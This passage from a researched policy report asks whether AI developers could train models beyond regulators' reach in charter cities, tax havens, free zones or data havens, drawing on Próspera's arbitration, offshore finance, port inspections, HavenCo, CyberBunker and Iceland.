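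On September 20, 2024, the Honduran Supreme Court declared the constitutional provisions and the organic law unconstitutional from the beginning. A repeal ends a right only from that day on, and a stability contract can reduce the harm. But if a court rules that the right never existed, the contract has nothing to protect, at least under Honduran law. A later court can therefore undo an exemption more completely than a later legislature can, a risk that both Romer's critics and his supporters had paid little attention to.

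### The arbitration

Honduras Próspera and two related companies had already taken the dispute to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body in Washington that administers arbitration between foreign investors and states. They filed the claim, case ARB/23/2, in December 2022.

Honduras first argued that the companies should have gone to Honduran courts before coming to ICSID. International law normally requires this, to give a state the chance to correct its own mistakes. ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) explains that the ICSID Convention reverses the rule, so a state that agrees to ICSID arbitration gives up the requirement unless it says otherwise in a treaty, law or contract. Only Israel, Costa Rica and Guatemala had ever notified ICSID of such a condition, and the tribunal found no sign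 that Honduras had. The tribunal rejected the objection on February 26, 2025, and the case moved on to the merits.

The companies originally claimed about $10.8 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's 2022 GDP, but they now claim $1.63 billion. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) still gave the figure as $10.7 billion in June 2026. For a government that is considering breaking a similar promise and sees a one-in-three chance of losing, the reduction lowers the expected cost from $3.6 billion to about $540 million.

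Castro's government also gave notice in February 2024 that Honduras would leave ICSID, and the country was out by the end of August. This did not stop Próspera's case, because the convention preserves any consent to arbitration that a state gave before leaving. Nasry Asfura, who succeeded Castro as president in January 2026, made rejoining one of his first priorities, and Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026) reports that Honduras became a member again on August 16. New investors can again take disputes to ICSID, but the withdrawal showed that a government can end that option for newcomers within six months.

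Even a complete victory would not guarantee the return of Próspera's legal system. The companies have asked the tribunal to restore their rights or, failing that, to award compensation. Other member states must enforce the part of an ICSID award that orders payment as if it were a judgment of their own courts, but they don't have to enforce the rest. If Honduras refused to restore the zone, no court in New York or London could make it do so. Like insurance, the treaty may get the investor some money back years later.

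### The investors' case and the critics' case

The investors say they did what Honduras asked. The government marketed the zones abroad, invited the founders to invest and approved their charter. The country's highest court had upheld the framework three years before they applied. After the repeal, they say, officials refused to state whether the stability contract still applied, which scared off lenders and tenants even though nobody closed the zone. They accuse Castro's government of packing the Supreme Court and describe the 2024 ruling as irregular. They can also cite the well-established principle of international law that a state may not use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty.

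Critics reply that the government that made the promise had no right to make it. Congress approved the zones only after removing the judges who had rejected almost the same plan. Juan Orlando Hernández led Congress then and was president when Próspera got its charter. A court in the United States later convicted him of drug trafficking and sentenced him to 45 years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him. According to Tercera Información, members of the committee that oversaw the zones were his trusted allies. In *Próspera*, an editorial for the Honduran station Radio Progreso, Flores (2026) contrasts the state's patience with Próspera with its treatment of the Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people. The authorities evicted a Garífuna protest camp that was demanding compliance with four rulings of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, while a foreign company kept operating in defiance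 of the Honduran Supreme Court.

The critics say that Congress replaced judges to get the zones approved, and the investors say that it did so again to get them annulled. If either is right, a constitutional guarantee in Honduras lasted only as long as the coalition behind it. This history weakens the investors' claim that they could reasonably expect 50 years of stability, since anyone investing in 2017 could have read about the 2012 ruling and the dismissals. It doesn't excuse Honduras from paying for a contract it signed. The tribunal may well find that Honduras broke its obligations and still award far less than the companies want.

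### The zone's status in late 2026

In September, *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) described the Honduran zones as legally void. Próspera is still operating, however, and on September 15 it appointed a "civil prosecutor", a title that sounds much like that of a state official.

Honduras's state attorney first considered talks (Lopez 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*), then filed a criminal complaint accusing two people connected with Próspera of treason and usurping public functions (Quintero 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). Próspera responded by proposing a dialogue with the state attorney and other institutions (El Heraldo 2026, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*). A few days earlier, the National Anticorruption Council, a Honduran watchdog,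 had called for talks on the matters that the court ruling left open (Sarmiento 2026, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*). The arbitrators planned an October inspection of the investments on Roatán and in the mainland port of La Ceiba.

Próspera has survived for two years since the Supreme Court annulled its legal basis, mostly because no Honduran authority has closed it. That may be enough for a clinic or a small software company, but a bank asked to lend several billion dollars for a data center would want a firmer legal basis.

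### Freedom Cities

Supporters of charter cities have also tried to bring the idea to the United States. In a campaign video in March 2023, Donald Trump promised up to ten "Freedom Cities" on federal land. Wired reported in March 2025 that advocates, including Próspera's chief of staff, were meeting administration officials and drafting legislation. The advocates wanted places where companies could run anti-aging drug trials, build nuclear reactors and put up buildings without prior approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Environmental Protection Agency.

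One proposed legal form was the **federal enclave**, an area where a state has given up jurisdiction to the federal government. Some military bases and national parks are enclaves. State laws in force at the handover generally continue there, but later ones don't apply unless Congress allows it. California's AI law would thus not apply to activities entirely within an enclave created there before 2025, but it would apply in one created today unless Congress overrode it.

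Most federal land, including the deserts and forests the government owns across the West, is not an enclave, so state law applies there much as it does on private land. A state would normally have to agree to give up its authority. Advocates would therefore need either the cooperation of the states whose rules they wanted to escape or an act of Congress that directly overrode those rules.

Congress could also repeal a charter city's special laws, as Honduras did. An American legislature cannot stop a later one from doing this, but it can create a right to damages. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting rules. Congress withdrew the rules in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the banks for breach of contract, but the banks did not get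 the rules back. American courts are more predictable than Honduran ones, but the legal protection against repeal is similar to Próspera's.

Data centers were not the main attraction in these plans, though they would gain from quicker approval of reactors. The federal government has since found simpler ways to help them. An executive order in July 2025 sped up permits for large data centers and opened federal land to them without creating a new city. Congress has not passed a Freedom Cities law, so the idea is still only a campaign promise and some draft bills.

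### Does any charter city host AI computing?

No charter city is known to host a frontier training cluster. Próspera's investors list projects including homes, a financial center and a hub for companies moving operations closer to the United States, but no large data center.

The nearest thing to a plan for an AI data center in a charter city is at NEOM, the new region that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. In February 2025 the Saudi company DataVolt agreed to develop a 1.5-gigawatt AI data center in NEOM's industrial district. Saudi officials have promised NEOM its own commercial law, which would bring it close to a charter city. But the state's sovereign wealth fund owns the project, so a developer there would depend on the Saudi government even if the region got separate courts.

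### Five years or fifty

Próspera's troubles would matter less if an AI developer needed stable law for only a short time. Suppose a host state has a probability *p* of withdrawing an exemption each year, independent of other years. The probability that the exemption survives *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance of withdrawal | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years | Survives 50 years |
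|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |

A 50-year promise of stable law has at least even odds of surviving only if the risk of its being broken stays below about 1.4 percent a year, and few democracies could credibly offer that on a contested subject. A five-year promise has even odds at a yearly risk of almost 13 percent. These figures assume that each year's risk is independent, but real risks jump at elections, as they did for Próspera.

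Chips need stable law for less time than buildings and power plants do. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and new generations reduce the value of old ones faster than that. A hypothetical $40 billion site might include $28 billion of chips and other computing equipment and $12 billion of buildings and a power plant that last 30 years. If the equipment loses 35 percent of its remaining value each year, it is worth about $3.2 billion after five years. The buildings and power plant, written off evenly, are still worth $10 billion. By then, they make up most of the value a host government could use as leverage.

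The two kinds of asset can have different owners. A local utility or the zone's developer could own the buildings and the power plant and lease them to an AI company for five years. The landlord would then carry the long-term risk and charge for it in the rent. If relations with the government worsened, the tenant could ship its chips out, provided the government let them leave and export controls allowed them into the next country. Because the site needs new chips every few years, the host government has a continuing reason to keep its promises, which it would not have with a mine or a dam.

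A developer that plans to run a data center for five years still needs the law to stay stable during construction as well. If construction takes three years, the developer needs about eight years of stability, which spans at least two elections in a country with four-year presidential terms.

A rough test is to compare Próspera's legal history with the life of a computing cluster switched on there in March 2021, on the day the company signed its stability contract. The cluster could have completed four training runs as long as GPT-4's before Congress repealed the zone law. When the Supreme Court annulled the zones, it would have been three and a half years old and, at the same rate of decline, worth 22 percent of its original price. By the time of the criminal complaint in September 2026, the cluster would have been due for replacement, and the zone was still open.

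The comparison makes Próspera look better than it should in one respect, because the settlement that Honduran officials have tolerated is a small one of homes, clinics and offices. A cluster worth billions of dollars, training a model that other governments wanted to inspect, would have attracted much more attention, and officials could have closed it simply by cutting off the power.

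## What does the record of offshore finance and shipping show?

Money and ships have been moving to places with lighter rules for decades, often only on paper. In *Offshore* (2023), Brian Nussbaum, a former intelligence analyst who teaches at the University at Albany, predicted that AI would do the same. He argued that once countries regulated AI seriously, companies would spread their operations over several jurisdictions until no single regulator could deal with all of them.

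His example is a firm that wants to swing a neighboring country's election with AI-written misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, and leases a data center in Brazil. The profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. Each step might be legal where it happens.

This firm would mainly run an existing model rather than train a leading one. Nussbaum accepted that the best systems of 2023 belonged to large companies with a lot to lose, and he expected models to shrink and spread to less careful owners. Capable small models have spread, but the largest training runs have also kept growing. His scheme therefore fits the misuse of existing models better than frontier training. Whether it fits frontier training at all depends on how havens work and what has made them change.

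### How money goes offshore

In offshore finance, an asset's legal owner is in the haven, while the asset and the people who benefit from it are elsewhere. Nussbaum describes a trust in Liechtenstein that owns a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht in Sardinia and an apartment in Miami. A Russian oligarch uses both. To learn the oligarch's name, an investigator in Miami would need answers from the Cayman Islands, then Jersey, then Liechtenstein.

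Corporations go offshore mostly to pay less tax, and much of what they do is legal. *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) describes the usual methods, such as borrowing from a sister company in a haven. For example, a factory that earns $100 million in a country with a 25 percent tax might pay $60 million of that as interest to the sister company. Its taxable profit would fall to $40 million and its tax from $25 million to $10 million, even though the factory and its workers had not moved. The haven would tax the $60 million lightly or not at all.

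Royalties on patents work the same way. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody knows the market price of a patent that has never been for sale.

### Why tax havens tend to be well governed

Dharmapala and Hines found that tax havens are, on average, better governed than other places, contrary to the common picture of lawless islands. They collected governance scores for 209 countries and territories, 33 of them havens. Each score averages up to five measures, including the rule of law and control of corruption, on a scale where the world mean is zero. Havens averaged 0.73, compared with −0.13 for other places.

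Most havens are also small. Only 8 of the 39 with population data had more than a million people. Among places below that size, a typical one had a 24 percent chance of being a haven if it was governed about as well as Brazil, and a 63 percent chance if it was governed about as well as Portugal. These estimates control for income, population, distance from the main sources of capital and other factors.

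The likely reason is that a low tax rate attracts few investors if they don't trust the government to keep it, which was also the problem Honduras had with Próspera. Dharmapala and Hines looked at what American companies owned in 60 countries in 1999. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 7 percent more investment. In the other half, the figure was under 2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

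Good government might also result from haven money rather than attract it. To test this, the two economists predicted each country's governance from the origin of its legal system (British, French and so on), which usually predates modern corporate taxes. The relationship held, but it could still be misleading if a British legal system also brought useful ties to London's banks. The journal version, *Which countries become tax havens?* (2009), describes the result as an association, whereas the earlier abstract called it an impact. The economists left Liberia out of the regressions because a civil war had wrecked its institutions long after it became a haven. Including it weakened some of the results but did not reverse them.

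A list of havens misses large countries that offer the same services as a small part of their economies. Nussbaum points to two US states, Delaware for companies and South Dakota for trusts.

The rewards for small states have been large. Haven economies grew by 3.3 percent per person a year between 1982 and 1999, compared with 1.4 percent for the world. A developer planning a data center worth tens of billions of dollars would presumably want the same reliable government that banks want, but most of the places that offer it are tiny. Bermuda's entire grid, for example, delivers about a tenth of a gigawatt.

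### Crime in weakly supervised free zones

Some zones attract business because few officials look inside. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published a study of money laundering in free zones in 2010. FATF (2010) describes free zones as places with "a minimum level of regulation". Using questionnaires and case studies, it found that authorities supervised zones loosely, kept poor records of the companies in them and often failed to coordinate with customs. The study shows how launderers use zones but could not measure how much they use them.

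Counterfeiting is easier to measure because customs officers record what they seize. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) compared half a million customs seizures with the growth of free zones in each economy, according to Just Style's *Free trade zones used to traffic counterfeit goods*. EUIPO (2018) reports that one additional zone was associated with a 5.9 percent rise in the value of an economy's fake exports. A 1 percent increase in the number of firms in the zones was associated with a 0.29 percent rise, so doubling the number of firms would mean a rise of roughly 22 percent if the pattern held that far. INTA's *Industry Research*, from the international association of trademark owners, adds that fakes made up twice as large a share of goods from economies with the 20 biggest zones as from those with none.

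The 5.9 percent figure is an average, so it doesn't show the effect of any particular zone. Governments also tend to build zones where trade is already growing, and more trade brings more counterfeits. The seizures support the researchers' conclusion that counterfeiters regularly misuse zones, but the figure probably includes some of this ordinary growth. Counterfeiters also use other routes. OECD's *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025) found that about 65 percent of seizures now involve small parcels and mail.

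#### A voluntary fix

In October 2019 the OECD's members adopted a recommendation on free zones. According to OECD (2019), criminals found opportunities in these zones because fewer customs officers were present. The recommendation asks governments to ensure that officials can enter zones, demand records and learn who owns the goods, and to encourage zones to follow a voluntary code of conduct. It is not legally binding, as the European Commission noted while the text was still a draft.

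Five years later the OECD asked all 39 participants (its 38 members and the EU) what they had done. According to OECD (2025), 20 replied, and 12 of those had zones or laws that the recommendation covered. All 12 reported that officials could inspect goods and activities in zones, but those powers were older than the recommendation. Only six of the 12 banned people convicted of economic or financial crimes, and only six required companies to be physically present in the zone. Four had taken steps to promote the code. Barcelona's zone was the first to be certified under it.

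These answers come from governments describing their own laws, and the governments with the worst zones were not asked. Neither Laos nor the United Arab Emirates belongs to the OECD. The report does find, however, that police and customs officers often wrongly believe that companies in a zone are outside national jurisdiction and that officers have no authority to enter. That problem would matter for an AI data center anywhere.

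#### The Golden Triangle

Online scam compounds in Southeast Asia have clustered in deregulated special economic zones, according to the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank. The best-known is the Golden Triangle zone in Laos, on the Mekong where Laos, Myanmar and Thailand meet. *Mekong Risk Monitor* (2025), a report by the organized-crime research group GI-TOC, describes the zone's history. In 2007 the Kings Romans Group, run by the Chinese businessman Zhao Wei, signed a 99-year lease on 39 square miles and built a large casino resort there. The zone's management provided its own security, using personnel from northern Myanmar. The casino was first used to launder drug money, according to the US Treasury, and later as cover for online gambling and scams. Some of the people carrying out the scams were trafficking victims working under duress.

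The Treasury imposed sanctions on the group in 2018, but the zone kept growing. By August 2024 it hosted most of a national scam industry that took in about $10.9 billion a year, and by late 2024 it had grown to an estimated 120,000 people.

Pressure from China, Thailand and the Lao government then had more effect. In August 2024 the authorities gave illegal businesses about two weeks to leave. International IDEA's *Laos* (2024) describes joint Lao and Chinese raids that reportedly detained more than 2,000 people, while GI-TOC puts arrests by Lao authorities at about 900 between August and December. The managers waited in Thailand or the Lao capital, and by January 2025 many Chinese nationals were coming back. The population had fallen to 65,300 by July 2025, before another deadline in November that was also announced in advance. In November 2026, *Kings Romans in Laos Turns Ghost Town After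 Scam Crackdown* (Kim, 2026) reported that dozens of commercial complexes stood empty.

Many of the scammers had moved elsewhere. GI-TOC listed Boten, another Lao zone, among their destinations in 2025. *Police In Laos Bust Massive 10-Story Scam Center In Special Economic Zone* (Tomas, 2026) reports that police arrested 135 people there in July 2026. Scam centers are easy to move because they mainly need laptops, phones and people. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips with its own power plant could not be moved on two weeks' notice.

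### What worked against tax havens

#### Bank information

Rich countries first asked tax havens for information. By 2004, after the OECD had listed uncooperative havens, 33 jurisdictions had promised to exchange information with foreign tax authorities, and five still refused: Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco. Dharmapala and Hines note that many of the promises depended on OECD members doing the same.

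In 2009 the G20 countries pushed tax havens to sign treaties that let tax authorities request details of particular accounts, but only if they already suspected someone. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) found that the treaties mostly moved deposits from havens that had signed many to havens that had signed few.

Automatic exchange closed much of that gap. Under a 2010 American law, foreign banks that don't report their American customers lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. More than 100 jurisdictions later adopted a common standard for exchanging account data, and the first exchanges took place in 2017. A bank in Jersey now reports a French customer's balance and income every year to Jersey's government, which sends the data to France without being asked.

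Elisa Casi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the common standard reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by 11.5 percent, and saw signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has not joined. In 2023 the EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that households still held offshore wealth equal to about a tenth of world GDP, but that evasion on it had fallen by a factor of about three in less than ten years as people began declaring the accounts they kept offshore. Estimates of undeclared wealth are uncertain because the wealth is hidden, and the standard leaves out most real estate.

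#### Grey lists

FATF publishes two lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It asks other governments to take countermeasures against those on the black list. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix these weaknesses, and FATF monitors them more closely until they finish it.

FATF's lists work through private firms. In 2010 the Guernsey Financial Services Commission used its *Prescribed Businesses Instruction (Number 09)* to pass FATF's warnings about Iran and other countries on to the island's lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Banks check customers from listed countries more carefully or drop them. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

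Uzbekistan fixed the faults that FATF had named in February 2008 and left enhanced monitoring two years later. Laos joined the grey list in February 2025 and aims to complete its plan by January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Laos, partners boost cooperation in fight against scam networks* (2026). The listing gives the Lao government its own reason to deal with the scam zones, although Chinese pressure started earlier and probably mattered more. The list puts less pressure on a rich financial center. Dubai's property market boomed while the United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024.

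#### The 15 percent minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax wherever they book profits. If a haven charges 5 percent on $100 million, another country where the group operates, usually its home, can collect the remaining $10 million. The group gains nothing from the low rate, so the haven has little reason not to collect the money itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 percent in 2025.

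The minimum tax would do much less to discourage a real data center, because governments designed it to target profits booked where a company has no physical operations. It exempts some profit each year, an amount that will settle at 5 percent of payroll plus 5 percent of the book value of buildings and equipment. At that rate, a company with $10 billion of chips and buildings in a zone could earn $500 million a year there before the minimum applied.

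The agreement also depends on large countries continuing to take part. In January 2026 the participants agreed to exempt US-based corporate groups from the rules that let other countries collect the shortfall, though a host country may still charge its own top-up tax.

### Flags of convenience and port inspections

Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and on the high seas it is subject mainly to the laws of the country whose flag it flies. An owner in Athens can register a tanker in Liberia without ever sending it there, and can hire a crew from the Philippines. A company in Virginia runs the Liberian register. Owners choose foreign registers like this one, known as flags of convenience, to pay less in taxes and wages and to face looser safety rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together now register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity.

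Nussbaum argues that if owners can escape regulation with objects as large and easy to track as ships, software will be even harder to control. But other governments can still inspect foreign-flagged ships in their ports without the flag country's permission, because the ships are in their territory. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to coordinate their port inspections of foreign ships.

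Inspectors check a ship's certificates, equipment and crew conditions. They can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and the delay often costs tens of thousands of dollars a day in lost earnings. They can also ban a ship that keeps failing. Inspectors apply the main safety treaties even to ships from countries that never signed them, so an owner cannot avoid the treaties by registering a ship in one of those countries. Inspectors under the Paris agreement now carry out about 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 percent end in detention.

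The agreement also ranks flags by their ships' records, and inspectors board ships from poorly ranked flags more often. That gives a register a commercial reason to turn away substandard ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have placed in the top group. Flag-of-convenience countries score 0.38 on Dharmapala and Hines's governance scale, above the world average but well below tax havens.

Port inspection fails when a ship can avoid strict ports. Many of the tankers that have carried Russian oil since the sanctions of 2022 are old, change flags often and sail between countries that apply little scrutiny. They don't need to call at strict ports such as Rotterdam because their oil has buyers elsewhere.

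### How far the comparison holds for AI

A developer can rearrange the ownership of a data center as easily as that of a yacht. A Cayman company could own the chips, a Jersey company could lease them, and a third company could own the finished model. This might lower the developer's taxes or make it harder to sue. But if the building is in Texas, a Texas official with a warrant can still enter it. To avoid Texas inspectors, the developer has to move the chips out of the state or train on someone else's chips abroad.

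| | What changes on paper | What remains physical | Where other governments have leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The owner and where profits appear | Almost nothing | Banks that need access to major currencies |
| A ship | The flag and the registered owner | The hull and its cargo | Ports where it calls |
| A data center | The owner, operator and tenant | Building, chips and power supply | Chip suppliers, lenders and the host state |
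| A finished model | The owner and licence terms | A file that anyone holding it can copy | Companies that sell or use it |

A finished model is much more like money. One with a trillion internal numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could train it in a zone, copy it to data centers in ten countries without any customs inspection, and sell the service through all of them. Governments could still regulate the companies that offer it to the public, and several proposals would apply tools from finance and shipping to AI, but none of these measures could recall a copy already in private hands. Inspecting the data center during training therefore matters more than inspecting a factory whose goods have to pass through customs.

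A large data center is easy to find because satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, although a photograph cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Even after a site is found, governments may not act. People could see the Kings Romans casino from across the Mekong, and the United States sanctioned its operator six years before the serious raids began.

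## What became of data havens?

A data haven is a place whose law lets people store or publish data that their own countries restrict. The term comes from the 1970s, when governments feared that companies would move databases of personal information abroad to escape new privacy laws. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose group of libertarian programmers, came to favor such places because people could use them to speak and trade without any government's permission. They wanted a haven that would work even if every other government objected, unlike a data embassy, which needs a treaty between two governments.

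### HavenCo

The best-known attempt at a data haven was HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on a platform in the North Sea. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the law professor James Grimmelmann reconstructed its history from company documents, British government files and the founders' accounts.

The British built the platform for antiaircraft guns in World War II. It measures 120 by 50 feet and stands seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 a British court acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform lay outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles. Britain extended the limit to twelve miles in 1987 and has claimed jurisdiction since, though it has never forced a confrontation. No country officially recognizes Sealand.

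HavenCo's founders, Ryan Lackey and Sean Hastings, met at a conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla in 1998. They ruled out Anguilla because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could close a company. They forecast that a Sealand operation would bring in revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year.

The founders offered to host casinos, pornography, anonymous payment systems and company records that no court could subpoena. They refused spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. Four armed guards would always be on duty, and nitrogen would fill the server rooms so that an intruder would need breathing equipment. If a government attacked anyway, the staff would switch off the customer's machine, perhaps destroy it, and refund the money. The founders told investors that in the worst case they would accept British law and run an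 ordinary hosting business.

Little of this existed. HavenCo admitted in 2002 that there was no nitrogen, and Lackey later said that visitors couldn't see the server rooms because there was nothing in them. The fiber cable to England was late, and the company providing service over it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The backup satellite link ran at 128 kilobits per second, about as fast as a good home connection at the time. HavenCo had about ten customers, mostly gambling sites, and Lackey estimated that it cost ten times as much as a comparable host on land.

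The founders had also promised Sealand's rulers large cash payments from profits that never came. Roy's son Michael, who ruled as regent, let the debt wait until late 2001. Then an adviser to the family began overruling Lackey on technical matters and warning that HavenCo was bad for Sealand's hopes of recognition. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed a service that would stream films from legally purchased DVDs to one viewer at a time per film. The family turned it down, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey complained that he faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

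In November 2002 Sealand took over HavenCo, agreeing to restructure its debts and issue shares. According to Lackey, the Bates family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his personal computers and left him $220,000 short. He called it nationalization. Michael Bates disputes this account and says he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo for almost no return. The new management later banned copyright infringement, and in 2008 the website went offline.

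### Why Sealand's law did not protect HavenCo

Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because Sealand had too little law rather than too much. HavenCo needed rules that bound Sealand's own rulers, and Sealand had none. Its constitution gave the prince the final say over legislation, government and the courts. The platform rarely had more than four residents, too few to support independent judges, political parties or a press. HavenCo's founders had reasoned in their business plan that the prince's family was unlikely to break its contract, because the founders would control the platform once they occupied it.

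Lackey could have sued in another country after the takeover. But a foreign court would first have had to rule that it had authority over Sealand, which would have destroyed the sovereignty HavenCo was selling. Próspera's investors had a better option because Honduras is a recognized state that had agreed to arbitration.

HavenCo couldn't protect its clients from their own courts either. If an Ohio company kept its email on Sealand, an Ohio judge couldn't seize the server but could order the executives to produce the email and jail them for contempt if they refused. Gambling sites had a similar problem with banks. They had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and then they usually rented servers there too.

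Even Sealand's independence relied on Britain's tolerance. Sealand's head of security said in 2001 that Britain wouldn't let a foreign power seize the platform. When the platform caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter rescued the guard.

Grimmelmann's explanation accounts better for how the founders lost their company than for why they had so few customers. A criminal could rent an ordinary server with a stolen credit card. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client HavenCo publicly confirmed, later found American free-speech law good enough and used a host in Arkansas. Dependable courts on Sealand would not have made the service cheaper. But the explanation fits the film-streaming episode well, because HavenCo existed to take such customers and Sealand refused this one before any government had complained.

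### Antigua's gambling servers

Unlike Sealand, Antigua and Barbuda was a state with courts. In the 1990s it began licensing online casinos and bookmakers through a free zone, and many of their customers were American.

The United States couldn't close servers in Antigua, but it could make it hard for Americans to pay. American banks began refusing gambling charges on their cards, and in 2006 Congress barred payment companies from handling money for unlawful online gambling. American owners also risked prison if they went home. Jay Cohen, who had co-founded a bookmaker in Antigua, returned to fight criminal charges. A New York jury convicted him in 2000, and he was sentenced to 21 months in prison. Antigua told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that jobs in the industry had fallen from about 3,000 to fewer than 500 by 2003.

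Antigua brought a WTO case that year, arguing that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. It won on appeal in 2005. The appeal judges accepted that a gambling ban could protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied its ban equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

The victory did little for Antigua's casinos. According to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, a WTO panel found in March 2007 that the United States had still not complied. Washington then decided to withdraw its promise to open the gambling market. That December, arbitrators limited Antigua's retaliation to $21 million a year, compared with the $3.4 billion it had requested.

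An island of that size can't hurt the United States with tariffs, so in 2013 the WTO authorized Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights (CARICOM). In 2017 Antigua's representative was still complaining of "14 long years of deprivation" (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists its status as "Pending".

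Antigua kept its promise to the casinos throughout, but they were still vulnerable because the customers and the banks were in the country whose law the casinos wanted to avoid.

### CyberBunker

CyberBunker relied on thick walls and secrecy instead of a friendly state. Its Dutch founder, known as Xennt, bought a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands in 1995 and started the business there. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, he bought a second bunker in 2013 from the German military. The five-story complex could withstand a nuclear attack and hosted several large online drug markets.

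But the data center, a former military bunker, was in Germany, and so were its staff. In September 2019 police raided it on an evening when they knew everyone would be out at a celebration dinner. They seized 403 servers, Data Center Dynamics reported. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of forming and belonging to a criminal organization and sentenced the main defendant to five years and nine months in prison, according to Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021). Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions in September 2023.

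The Trier court acquitted all eight CyberBunker defendants of aiding some 250,000 crimes allegedly committed by customers. The presiding judge held that knowing about some customers' illegal services did not prove an intent to help them, according to crypto.news' *German hosting stored in NATO bunker confronts TornadoCash-like verdict*. Prosecutors also opened 227 cases against customers. Although the police had the servers, CyberBunker's anonymity kept prosecutors from identifying many of the customers, and they had to drop most of the cases.

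### Iceland

Iceland tried to become a haven openly, through ordinary legislation. In June 2010 its parliament unanimously approved the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative, a plan for strong protection of free speech, journalists' sources and whistleblowers. *Beyond WikiLeaks* (Cabello Fernández-Delgado and Vera Balanza, 2012) describes it as the reverse of a tax haven, since it would help people publish information instead of hiding money. Parliament told the government to prepare new laws, but the vote did not itself change any.

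The IMMI campaigners expected the full package to take a few years, according to their own *Iceland to become International Transparency Haven*. Progress was slow, and some of the bills were still drafts in 2019.

Icelandic courts did defend an unpopular publisher. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered Valitor, the local partner of Visa and MasterCard, to stop blocking donations to WikiLeaks, the site that publishes leaked government documents. *1. International Law* (2015), a blog from a course on Icelandic media, has a short account. However, the order applied to an Icelandic company, and Iceland has no such power over the card networks' headquarters. In 2018 the same court upheld an order to block two websites for copyright infringement, as a court elsewhere in Europe might have done.

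Grimmelmann argues that Iceland has a police force, a public that supports the law and a parliament founded in 930, all of which Sealand lacked. Those institutions make Iceland's promises more believable but also limit what it will promise. Big Think's *Risk in Icelandic Media Haven* quotes *The Economist*'s warning that a single democracy can hardly stand far outside international norms. Iceland depends on foreign trade and payment networks, and it never offered to host drug markets or pirated films.

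### The AI barge that never existed

On October 30, 2023, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI, a company called Del Complex announced the "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster". It was supposed to be a solar-powered barge in international waters with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its own security force, where developers could train models beyond the reach of the order and the EU's AI Act. The post got more than 2 million views, and some technology sites reported the project as real.

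The barge was an artwork. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that Del Complex calls itself an "alternate reality corporation" and sells clothing and digital collectibles. Its website included AI-generated photographs with garbled text. Sterling Crispin, who promoted the project and was listed as one of its researchers, agreed to answer Vice's questions only in character. Art Blocks, a digital art platform, describes Crispin as a conceptual artist and software engineer. Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* traced the pictures of the barge to photographs of the Estrella del Mar III, a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for Santo Domingo.

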